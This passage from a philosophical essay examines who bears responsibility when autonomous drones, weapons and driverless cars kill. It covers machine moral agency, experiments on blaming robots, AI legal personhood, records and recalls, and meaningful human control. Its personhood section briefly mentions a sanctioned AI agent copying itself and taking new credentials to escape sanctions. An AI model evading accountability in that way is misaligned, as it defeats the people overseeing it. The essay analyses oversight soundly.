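A true responsibility gap would require the launch itself to be justified. An army might test a drone on thousands of flights, then send it against an empty stretch of trench with no civilians for miles. If a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed carried the drone to a distant village, where it killed a farmer, nobody would be to blame for his death. Lauwaert and Oimann would concede this, and Simpson and Müller's tolerances allow it. The farmer's family would still be owed an explanation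 and help. Such a case is possible, but it is very different from sending experimental drones into a city.

Nobody has publicly established the facts needed to assign firm blame for the strike, including whether the station supplied the Russian army's opponents, how often the drones had failed before, and what the officers knew about those failures. If Ukraine's account of the attack is broadly right, the strongest suspicion falls on those who approved the drone for use over a city and those who ordered the attack. The developers' share of the blame is harder to judge, because the published accounts don't suggest that a recognition error caused the deaths.

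A criminal court might convict fewer people than deserve moral blame. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, most crimes require intent and knowledge, so a commander who was merely reckless could escape conviction there. Miller denies that there is a moral gap in responsibility but allows that there could be a legal one.

The same reasoning applies to a driverless car if the right party takes the commander's place. Lauwaert and Oimann choose the car's owner or occupant, who knows that it might hit a cyclist. But a passenger in a driverless taxi cannot influence its software. The company that runs the taxi chooses where it drives, sees the test results and can withdraw the fleet, so its position is much closer to the commander's. Sending out cars that injure far fewer people than human drivers do is not reckless in itself, but failing to fix a known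 fault in how they behave around school buses might be. If no reasonable test would have revealed a fault, perhaps nobody is to blame for the crash, but an insurer can still compensate the cyclist.

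## Blaming or punishing the machine itself

When several officers, engineers and companies share the fault for a death, holding the machine itself accountable can look simpler. People who propose this may have any of four measures in mind:

- treating the machine as a moral agent, which can deserve blame and punishment;
- giving it legal personality, so that victims can sue it and collect money from it;
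- correcting it, or taking it out of service, after it does harm;
- making it keep records from which people can trace how it came to act as it did.

A machine would have to understand what it did to deserve blame, but not to be the defendant in a civil case, receive a software update or store a log. Someone can therefore think it absurd to blame a drone and still want its software corrected and its records preserved.

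### Moral agency without a mind

The standard view limits moral agency to beings that can act on moral reasons and can fairly be blamed. *Structural Ethics* (Brey, 2014) lists a third feature, that others expect a moral agent to keep to moral standards. A drone that attacks fuel tanks has at most this third feature, since people expect its attacks to be lawful.

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argued for a much wider definition, under which a moral agent need not have free will, mental states or responsibility. They first set three conditions for being an agent at all:

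1. Interactivity: its state changes in response to its surroundings, as when a drone turns after its camera picks up a tank.
2. Autonomy: it can also change its state without any outside stimulus, as when a drone begins a new search pattern after a set time.
3. Adaptability: it can change the rules that govern its own behaviour, as a drone would if it learned from each attack how to choose the next target.

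Floridi and Sanders count such an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil. They judge it by whether its actions respect a threshold, which for software can be a number, so the judgment doesn't depend on knowing its intentions. Suppose a drone must never attack if the estimated chance that the target is a civilian exceeds 1%. The drone is morally good if all its actions respect that threshold and evil if any violates it.

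They conclude that the drone can be accountable without being responsible. By "accountable" they mean that the drone is the source of the harm, so people may evaluate its conduct and respond by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. They do not mean that it deserves blame. A drone cannot be accountable in the usual sense, so their disagreement with the standard view is partly about what the word means.

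The proposal is useful in practice because an examiner can record that a driverless taxi illegally passed a school bus before anyone knows whether a programmer was careless. But a family told that a drone crossed a threshold still does not know who set it, who tested the drone or who will pay.

Whether a machine counts as an agent also depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features being considered. An officer who sees only where a learning drone flies and what it attacks will say it changes its own rules, while an engineer who can read its program may see a fixed procedure for updating numbers.

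Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf used this difference in their reply, *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, published in 2008. They pictured a machine's program as a table of rules. They argued that a machine that cannot modify its table is not a moral agent, however independent it looks to its users, and that its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. They thought the designer would still bear strong responsibility even if the machine could rewrite the entire table. This seems right, because designers have the engineer's view and should not escape responsibility because of how the machine looks to somebody else. The argument about fixed tables also covers any drone whose engineers freeze its neural network before delivery.

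### Switching off or retraining a drone

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, the philosopher Kenneth Himma argues that it is rational to praise or censure only beings that can have conscious states such as pride and shame. Other philosophers doubt that something that has never felt pain can understand why inflicting it is wrong. Sparrow argued that a machine could be blamed only if it could suffer punishment.

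Suppose a reusable drone kills soldiers who have surrendered and then flies back to base. The army could switch it off for good or retrain its software. Either response achieves some of what people want from punishment:

| Purpose of punishment | Jailing a guilty officer | Switching off the drone | Retraining the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the wrongdoer suffer as deserved | Possible | No, if it feels nothing | No, if it feels nothing |
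| Deterring others | Other officers may take more care | Other drones carry on as before | Other drones carry on as before |
| Reform | Possible, if he sees what he did wrong | No | Its behaviour may improve |
| Protecting future victims | He commands nobody while in prison | Yes, from this drone | Yes, if the retraining works |
| Condemning the wrong | The court tells him and the public | Only people get the message | Only people get the message |

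Switching off one drone gives little protection if the army owns 1,000 with the same software, because the other 999 would probably do the same thing in the same situation. Sensible engineers would retrain all of them, including the 999 that have harmed nobody. No one would call this unfair to those drones, because retraining is a repair and doesn't depend on what they deserve. Jailing 999 other officers for one officer's crime, however, would be gravely unjust.

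The philosopher Zac Cogley, writing in The Gradient, takes the idea of punishing robots more seriously. He argues that a military robot able to deal with people could not rely on fixed rules, because human behaviour is too inventive. It would have to learn from criticism, as soldiers do, and would need an internal state that represents an action as wrong and how serious the wrong was, and that makes the robot revise how it will treat similar situations. Cogley calls this state "machine guilt". He supposes that the robot would feel no pain and would have moral competence only within its job, just as AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, would be no help at chess.

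Cogley thinks such a robot could be morally responsible and blameworthy. In his view, whether people would have reason to punish it depends on why they punish one another. If blame is a way of changing behaviour, as Schlick and Smart believed, it would make sense to reprimand a robot that improves when reprimanded. But an engineer could get the same improvement by entering a low score in a training program, and few people would call that blame. For a retributivist, a robot without feelings cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Building a robot that could suffer would not help much, since its makers would be adding suffering to the world mainly because other people want to see it suffer.

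People blame companies and courts fine them, even though companies feel no pain. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, accepts that companies can be morally responsible but denies that machines designed by people can be. Companies also differ from drones in having directors who understand a reprimand, shareholders who lose money when a court fines the company, and managers who can change its rules. A fine imposed on a drone would affect only whoever pays for its operation.

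### How people judge machines in experiments

Many people blame machines all the same. In an experiment published in 2012, 40 students each played a game in which they could win $20 by finding seven objects in a room. A humanoid robot called Robovie judged the game. Everyone found more than seven, but Robovie insisted that they had found only five and refused them the prize. As The Gradient recounts, the experimenters were secretly controlling the robot, though 71% of the students thought it was acting on its own. Afterwards 65% held it accountable to some degree. None of them would have held a vending machine accountable, and most would have held a person fully accountable. Because the sample was so small, the share of similar people who would hold the robot accountable could be anywhere from about 50% to 80%.

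The psychologist Bertram Malle has run many of the later experiments. In one, published with colleagues in 2015, a repairman inspecting a switch in a coal mine sees a train with no brakes carrying four miners towards a wall. He can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one miner. In another version, a repair robot is at the switch. Participants expected the robot, more than the man, to sacrifice the one miner, and they blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing.

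Only the second result has held up well. In 2025, Malle and a larger team reported 13 studies of similar dilemmas, with more than 7,000 participants, in the journal *Cognition*. People held humans and robots to broadly similar norms but consistently blamed robots more for failing to act. They may have made allowances for a person facing a terrible choice but not for a robot, although the evidence for this explanation was mixed. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (2021), Malle and Scheutz had also concluded from earlier research that people impose the same norms on both. The dispute about norms is not over, however, because Kneer and Viehoff reported in 2025 that people's view of the right choice can depend on whether a human or an AI has to make it.

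*AI in the Sky*, a 2019 chapter by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, moves the dilemma to war. Terrorists are preparing a suicide bombing, and commanders have approved a missile strike on their compound, but a child is in danger of being killed. Depending on the version, a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI program decides whether to launch the missile or cancel the strike. For the first of three studies, the researchers recruited 720 participants online and paid them 35 cents each.

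In explaining their answers, 51% of participants who read about the drone and 29% of those who read about the AI denied that it could be a moral decision-maker, with remarks such as "it's a machine". Malle and colleagues left these people out of the comparison but removed nobody from the pilot's group on these grounds. That was reasonable for their purpose, but the results for machines therefore come from the people most willing to blame one.

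Among the rest, 26% thought the pilot was wrong to cancel and 15% thought he was wrong to launch. For the two machines, the figures were 20% and 28%. Participants also rated blame from 0 to 100. They blamed the pilot somewhat more than the machines for cancelling, by 0.28 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers spread). If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen participant who judged the pilot would assign more blame than one who judged a machine about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Participants blamed the pilot less than the machines for launching, by 0.16 standard deviations.

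A second study, with 549 participants, produced much the same pattern for the AI. In a third, with 556, the researchers removed the word "autonomous" from all but the first description of the drone, and the difference between the drone and the pilot became too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also asked participants what each decision-maker ought to do. Support for launching was about 83% for the pilot and the AI, and 80% for the drone.

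In the mine case, people blamed a robot more than a man for doing nothing at the switch, but in the missile case they blamed a military machine less than a pilot for cancelling the strike. Malle and colleagues suggest that the commanders' approval of the strike explains the difference. A pilot who launches is partly excused because he is following orders, whereas a pilot who cancels is going against them. People may have seen the machines as outside the chain of command. When the pilot had full authority to decide, the extra blame he received for cancelling fell from over 20 points to 8.5. This fits the explanation, though the change was just short of statistical significance.

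In real accidents, the person and the machine have often both made mistakes. Edmond Awad and colleagues studied such cases in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control, one driving and the other able to intervene. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues feared that juries would therefore be too lenient with faulty cars, and suggested that national safety rules might be needed.

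The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* put two-thirds of the fault on the driver, which fits the pattern, but one verdict cannot confirm it. The jurors may also have been right to assign him that share, because he was looking for his phone.

The tendency may reverse in war. Markus Kneer and Markus Christen (2024) gave people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's story about the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. Participants were quite willing to hold the aircraft morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved. Perhaps people expect a driver to supervise the car but think a commander has handed the decision to the weapon. If so, saying that a weapon "decides" could help officers avoid blame they deserve.

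### Why being blamed is different from deserving it

All of these participants judged imaginary events or the loss of a $20 prize, so their answers are only early evidence of how the public would react to a real killing. Even perfect evidence of public reactions would not show whether a machine deserves the blame.

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace the difficulty to an old dispute about Strawson's view of resentment. One side holds that reactions such as resentment are what make someone responsible. The other holds that responsibility depends on abilities such as control and understanding, and that other people's resentment is at best a clue that those abilities are present. The experiments are most awkward for the first side, because if responsibility consists in how people react, and people blame robots, then robots would seem to be responsible.

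Oimann and Tollon point out that this would also let a majority make young children morally responsible by starting to blame them. Defenders of the first side usually answer that a reaction must fit its object. A swimmer who mistakes a piece of wood for a snake has a sensible reason to be afraid, but the fear does not fit the wood. Likewise, a person who believes that a drone killed out of contempt may have an understandable reason to resent it, but the resentment fits only if the drone is capable of contempt. Nothing known about the software in Zaporizhzhia suggests that it was.

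Psychology can also help designers and lawyers anticipate how people will assign blame. One risk is that people will shift blame from the company that sold a machine to the machine itself if it has a name and a voice.

### A legal person with its own money

The law can make something pay for damage without assuming that it deserves blame. Companies are legal persons, and New Zealand gave the Whanganui River that status in 2017. That February, the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the European Commission to consider ways of compensating people injured by robots, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and limited liability for manufacturers, owners or users who paid into such a fund. Parliament also asked it to consider whether, in the long run, the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they caused.

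More than 150 specialists in law, robotics and related fields objected to legal personality for robots in a 2018 open letter. They thought the Parliament had an exaggerated idea of what robots could do. They also argued that no existing model of legal personality suited a robot. If the law treated it like a human being, it would acquire human rights, and if it were treated like a company, it would need people behind it to direct it. Noel Sharkey, who signed the letter, suspected manufacturers of trying to escape responsibility for their machines. In a 2017 article, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant similarly warned that people could use robots as a shield against liability. The Parliament changed course in October 2020 and passed a resolution stating that AI systems did not need legal personality.

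Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind revived the idea in a more limited form in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025). They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. A machine could, for instance, be sued without having a right to vote or a claim to be conscious. They ask which duties it would be useful to assign to a machine, and leave aside what the machine really is.

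Leibo and colleagues want rules similar to maritime law for AI agents that have no identifiable owner, such as a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. A ship can cause enormous damage while its owners are in another country, hidden behind a chain of shell companies, so courts in many places let a victim sue the ship itself. If the owners do not come forward to defend it and settle the claim, the court can seize the ship and sell it.

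This is a good answer to a problem that drones and driverless taxis seldom raise. Waymo's cars have a well-known owner with plenty of money. The state that sent the drones to Zaporizhzhia is also known, but the families cannot make it pay. Seizing the machine would not help them, because a drone that explodes leaves only wreckage. A ship, by contrast, is worth suing because it is valuable and a court can hold it in harbour.

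Leibo and colleagues draw on Roman law for a way to pay for damage caused by AI agents. A Roman slave owner could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to trade with, and was liable for those dealings only up to the fund's value. An AI agent might likewise have to hold registered capital or insurance before it could operate.

But a taxi owns only what people have given it, so the money would come from the manufacturer, the operating company or the passengers through their fares, much as it does now. Pooling that money matters more than giving the taxi legal personality. No single taxi could cover the $43 million in compensation that the Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay, but contributions of $5,000 a year for each of 10,000 taxis would raise $50 million a year. Ordinary insurance already pools money this way without making any car a legal person.

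Legal personality would mainly change how much money victims could recover. If each taxi were a separate legal person with a fund of $5 million and nobody else were liable, victims with a $43 million claim would receive less than an eighth of it. A New York court considered a similar arrangement involving human drivers in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966). John Walkovszky had been run over by a taxi belonging to one of ten companies in which William Carlton had an interest. Each company owned just two taxis and carried the minimum insurance of $10,000. The court held that dividing the business among thinly insured companies was not enough by itself to make Carlton personally liable. A law that made every robot a separate legal person could offer the same protection to any manufacturer, unless it also kept the manufacturer liable for whatever the fund could not pay.

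Leibo and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which an owner avoids liability by arguing that he neither controlled nor foresaw what his AI did, and so keeps the profits while strangers bear the risk. Legislators can prevent this more simply by making the owner or insurer pay regardless of fault, as Britain has done for insurers of self-driving cars. A compulsory fund would still be useful if a company went bankrupt before paying its victims, but it could be attached to the company's licence as easily as to the car.

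An artificial legal person would also be hard to identify. Leibo and colleagues note that a sanctioned AI agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as some business owners close an indebted company and reopen it under another name. They propose giving agents permanent identities, listing them in a register, and requiring deposits that an agent would forfeit for misconduct. Cars already have number plates and serial numbers, but their software is harder to track because the program from a banned taxi could be running in another company's fleet the next day.

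### Logs, recalls and permits

Records help victims more than giving a machine legal status would. Uber's test car logged what its sensors detected, so investigators could show how its software misjudged Elaine Herzberg before the car hit her. Without that log, they might have had good evidence only of the safety driver's failure.

A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping requires cars with such systems to record when the system was switched on or off and when it asked the driver to take over. These records can show whether the person or the car was driving, but not why the car failed to brake. To investigate that failure, engineers need the sensor data and the exact version of the software, so that they can replay the scene and find out which changes would have made the car stop. Even then, they may be unable to explain a neural network's mistake in terms that a grieving family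 would recognise as a reason.

Whoever holds the records can keep them from the people who need them. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that Tesla had told the plaintiffs in the Benavides case it did not have key data from the crash, which a hacker working for them later recovered from the car's computer. Tesla denied deliberately hiding anything. A revised European directive on product liability covers software and applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. Under it, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. That gives companies a reason to keep good records and hand them over.

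A recall protects other people from the same fault. One software update can correct a whole fleet within days, while no one can retrain every careless motorist in a city. The correction may not work, as with Waymo's taxis and the school buses in Austin. A recall also offers people the fault has already injured only some assurance that others will be spared and, perhaps, evidence for a claim.

Regulators have more power over a company when they can withdraw its permission to operate. California's suspension of Cruise's permits stopped the cars and ended the company's business in the state, which no sanction on a single taxi could have done. The woman whom one of its taxis had dragged still had to claim compensation from the company separately.

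Armies rarely face an outside authority of this kind. No regulator can order the Russian army to correct its drones' software or ground the drones, and the relatives of the three people killed in Zaporizhzhia have no permit hearing to attend or insurer to contact. Ukrainian specialists have read the minicomputers from Russian drones, though, and their findings might one day help a prosecutor show who approved the software and what it could recognise.

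## Human control from a distance

Punishing a drone or giving it legal personality would do little for the people it harms. The other common proposal is to keep a human in charge of the machine, if necessary from another continent. Campaigners and diplomats call this "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 brought into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013.

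The phrase "meaningful human control" includes the word "meaningful" because a person can sit at the controls and decide very little. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) quote a description of someone "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on" and try to define what such a person lacks.

### Tracking and tracing

The two philosophers started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility. On this theory, people are responsible for an act if the process behind it could respond to strong reasons for acting differently, and if that process is their own. A woman fails the first requirement if severe agoraphobia keeps her indoors even when she knows her neighbour is lying injured in the street. A victim of brainwashing fails the second because the process behind the act is not their own.

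Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act. Meaningful human control then has two conditions:

1. Tracking: the whole system, people included, responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend.
2. Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may justly hold him or her to account for it.

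Tracking concerns what the system would do in different circumstances. Suppose a commander would call off any attack that endangered children. A drone tracks that reason only if it would hold fire whenever children were present, and a clean record over empty fields does not show that it would. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well by relying on the snow in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

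Tracing can lead back to an earlier choice, as it did with the driver who knew he had epilepsy. An airline pilot likewise has a duty to check beforehand that the cockpit systems will let him do his job, and designers have a duty to make that check possible. The condition fails if the necessary understanding is split between people. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume the commander is responsible, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon.

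A system can meet both conditions and still be used to do wrong. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, she controls it and is guilty. The tracking condition also leaves open whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this depends on the setting. That is reasonable, but it allows a manufacturer to claim that its system meets the condition by picking an undemanding list of reasons.

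The conditions give different results for three kinds of remote worker:

| Role | What the person does | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot of one drone | Watches the video, steers and fires | Good, if the video and intelligence are right | Usually clear, since the pilot and commander know the aircraft |
| Supervisor of many drones | Approves or stops attacks that software proposes | Depends on the software detecting what would make her object | Weak if nobody has taught her how the software fails |
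| Assistant to a driverless car | Answers requests from the car but does not steer | Depends on the car detecting that it needs help | Lies mainly with the company, which knows the software and runs the service |

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, applied the tracking condition to cars that switch between human and automated driving. They compared the condition with the traffic psychologist John Michon's account of control, which divides driving into planning a route, choosing manoeuvres, and steering and braking. A remote assistant usually helps only with manoeuvres, for example by confirming that the car may cross a line to pass a parked lorry. The car has to brake by itself if a child runs out.

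### Eight hours of watching in Kabul

The American drone that killed ten civilians in Kabul on August 29, 2021, had a human crew, and many other people were watching the car it targeted. Three days earlier, an attack at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. A team based in Qatar was trying to prevent another attack, according to Roque's *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*.

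General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), described the day in a briefing transcribed in CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021). Intelligence reports had repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, and up to six Reaper drones were watching a compound the military linked to the Islamic State's Afghan branch.

- 8:52 a.m.: a white Corolla arrives at the compound, and its occupants collect a bag;
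- 11:19 a.m.: three men unload bags and jugs at a site that includes an aid organisation's office;
- 3:47 p.m.: the car leaves the same site, loaded with items the team takes for explosives;
- 4:51 p.m.: it backs into a compound about three kilometres from the airport;
- 4:53 p.m.: a Hellfire missile hits it.

The team reported two men at the scene, one in the car and one beside it. The driver was the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi. The youngest of the seven children killed, Hayat, was two, according to CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in war.

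The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had been directly involved. In the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), he blamed the deaths on errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Ahmadi's stops were ambiguous. Someone who expected a bomb and didn't know whose office it was could mistake aid workers loading containers into a car for bombers.

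Some people who might have corrected the mistake had little chance to do so. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that support teams could send the strike team more context only through a secure chat. It also reported Said's finding that careful study of the video afterwards showed evidence of a child at the compound two minutes before the launch. The strike team had reported only two men there.

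McKenzie said the strike was not "rushed", but he also said his forces lacked the time to study the target's habits. Both statements can be true, because the team followed the car for eight hours but looked at the place where the children were for only two minutes.

Control failed by the first of the two conditions. The missile hit the car the crew had aimed at, but they chose it because of false beliefs about the driver and the people around him. A police officer at a checkpoint could have opened the boot and asked Ahmadi what he was carrying, though the officer would have been risking his life if there had been a bomb. Distance protected the team from that risk, but it also prevented them from using the simplest way to find out what was in the car.

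Identifying the people responsible for an outcome does not guarantee that they will face consequences. McKenzie called himself "fully responsible" for the strike, but Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that Said, the investigator, described "an aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. OPB's *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (2021) quotes Pentagon spokesman John Kirby as saying he did not expect "issues of personal accountability".

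Human Rights Watch (2021) saw the decision to punish nobody as part of a repeated failure to respond to civilian deaths. The full investigation is classified, as are parts of a later review, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022). Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether any one person should have caught the mistake.

The strike shows that remote crews can fall short of the standard expected of a careful soldier even with several people, hours of video and a human pulling the trigger. A single case does not show how often they make such mistakes.

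### When software proposes the target

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews got a false belief from a computer, rather than forming it themselves as people had in Kabul. The Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and recommends which to shoot down. On March 23, a British Tornado jet was returning from a mission when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an enemy missile. The battery's crew fired, killing the jet's two airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams.

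A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

Ten days later another Patriot battery killed Nathan White, an American navy pilot. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the computer displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, and because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired. The officer was on the loop, but did not realise that this order would launch the missiles. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving operators more control over the Patriot.

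Reports about Lavender, an Israeli military system, describe many more hurried decisions. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham of the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the Gaza war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was male. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

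At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. If the 10% figure applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of those people would have been marked by mistake. Checking a target's sex would catch the women marked by mistake but miss the men, such as a civilian who had inherited a militant's phone.

The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the review records, and the officers' account does not establish that all 37,000 people were attacked. But if the officers described the 20-second check accurately, the officer approving the target took part in the decision without exercising meaningful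 control over it.

### How supervisors miss mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied it in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Volunteers playing drone operators saw a rapid series of images labelled as enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its label, and had to identify it and decide whether to fire. A robot offered an opinion chosen at random.

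The volunteers' first answers were right about 70% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell to about 50%. To see how bad advice can do this, suppose an operator is right about 70 of 100 images, the robot contradicts her on all of them, and she switches her answer 60% of the time whether she was right or wrong. She keeps 28 of her correct answers and corrects 18 of her mistakes, so she ends up right about 46.

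In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid and some without. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

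Trained officers may do better than students and volunteers, but the Patriot crews' training had encouraged them to trust the computer. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task. Automation bias was strongest among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that teaching operators how a system fails would help more than making them familiar with it.

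Supervisors also become less attentive over long hours. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported that people watching a pointer for occasional double jumps missed more of them after the first half hour. A supervisor of drones or cars who almost never has to intervene has a similarly dull job. Better software can make the job harder, because she gets less practice and has less reason to pay attention.

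Distance also adds delay. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about seven metres in half a second, so a half-second delay would make a remote driver start braking seven metres late, even with perfect reflexes. Satellite links to large military drones can have longer delays, which is one reason crews near the runway have traditionally handled take-off and landing. A camera zoomed in on one car also leaves out most of the street, and the pilot can't hear children's voices through it.

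### Madeleine Clare Elish's moral crumple zone

If the supervisor misses a mistake, she may also take most of the blame. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame and so protect the organisation that built it. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

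The case of Rafaela Vasquez, the only party prosecutors charged over the fatal Uber crash, resembles the split that prevents tracing. Uber decided what the software could do and which emergency systems were active, while Vasquez had the duty to make up for whatever the software got wrong.

Someone can be a crumple zone in Elish's sense and still be at fault, as long as they also take the blame that others deserve. The term therefore does not excuse her for looking at her phone. One test is how often conscientious people in the same job would fail. If many would lose concentration after hours of watching an empty road, the company should have expected it and designed the job differently.

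*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms in disaster response, recommends assigning accountability to specific roles in advance, because otherwise it tends to fall on the operator nearest the system. In Kabul, responsibility was instead spread over so many people that nobody was punished. An outside prosecutor had brought the case against Vasquez, whereas the armed forces judged their own members and had little reason to single anyone out.

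### Why armies remove the link

Armies could respond to these weaknesses by giving supervisors more time and better information, but the war in Ukraine has pushed them toward less human control, because jammers cut the radio links that pilots depend on. Last-mile autonomy lets a drone finish its attack without the link. Some drones instead trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control despite radio jamming. But the cable is heavy, can snag, and limits how far the drone can fly.

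Speed is another reason. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last five kilometres to a ship in about 17 seconds. If three arrive together, the crew has less than six seconds for each, including the time the gun needs to aim and fire.

Large numbers of drones produce the same shortage of time. Suppose each drone finds a possible target every ten minutes and a careful operator needs 30 seconds to judge it. She could keep up with at most 20 drones, and only if their requests were evenly spaced. With 50 drones she would have 12 seconds per target, less than the time reported for Lavender. Real requests would come in bunches, since drones over the same battle tend to find possible targets at the same time.

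In a swarm, the drones coordinate among themselves and the operator sees a combined picture. Longo points out that software has already filtered and ranked what appears on the operator's screen. If the software has left out a detail that would be a reason to reject a target, the operator cannot object on that basis, so her veto is more limited than it seems.

### Seumas Miller's case for staying on the loop

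Seumas Miller wants to ban weapons that leave people out of the loop and prefers a human in the loop wherever that works, but he thinks weapons with a human on the loop are sometimes acceptable. He gives the example of a warship under attack by many piloted aircraft, with no civilians in the area. The crew cannot select and shoot at each aircraft quickly enough, so a computer does it while they watch.

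The crew must be able to switch the weapon off or take over its controls, and switching it off must not leave them in a worse position than if they had never turned on the automatic mode. On this account, they are responsible for letting it run because they could have stopped it. They do not need to judge each aircraft separately, since they have already decided that the whole squadron is attacking.

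Miller distinguishes this from two other situations. In the easiest, the operator has enough time and information to judge every target before the weapon fires, so her override works much like an approval. In the hardest, a single attacker is near civilians, and the operator could press the stop button but doesn't have time to make an informed decision. Miller calls this a more acute dilemma and thinks using the weapon might still be justified if a great many civilians would die unless the attacker is stopped.

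That last case is hard to reconcile with the idea of being on the loop. An operator who cannot tell whether to press the button adds little to the control that commanders exercised when they deployed the weapon. Preventing a disaster might justify the attack, but it would do so equally if no operator were present.

Miller also finds it hard to see why anyone would design a weapon without an override when they could include one. One reason is that a remote override needs a working link, and armies most want autonomous drones in places where jamming may break it. A ship's crew can switch off the gun beside them by hand, but the people who launched a drone 14 kilometres away depend on the link. His argument therefore supports defensive weapons with a crew nearby much better than it supports long-range attack drones.

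### Limits set before launch

Another reply is that people can exercise control before an attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an argument by Mark Roorda that nobody has to approve each attack if commanders have followed proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's. A commander can choose the place, the time and the type of target so that the weapon is used only in situations it can handle. If she uses it in other situations, the responsibility is hers. Peter Asaro and the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell disagree and want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

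Time limits show what advance control can achieve. Suppose civilian cars use a road near the front at random, once every 30 minutes on average. The chance that at least one appears while a drone is hunting there for *t* minutes is

1 − e^(−*t*/30).

The chance that someone comes along the road is about 6% over two minutes and about 86% over an hour. A commander who has just seen the road empty can therefore be much more confident that it will stay empty for the next two minutes than for the next hour. Miller adds other limits, including a short range, a small warhead, no civilians nearby, and no learning during the mission.

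Limits protect people only from the dangers their author thought about. The Zaporizhzhia drone was reportedly limited to one petrol station and certain kinds of object, but this did not protect people beside an apartment building on the way there. A limit on the flight path might have saved them, and a ban on using experimental drones over the city would have.

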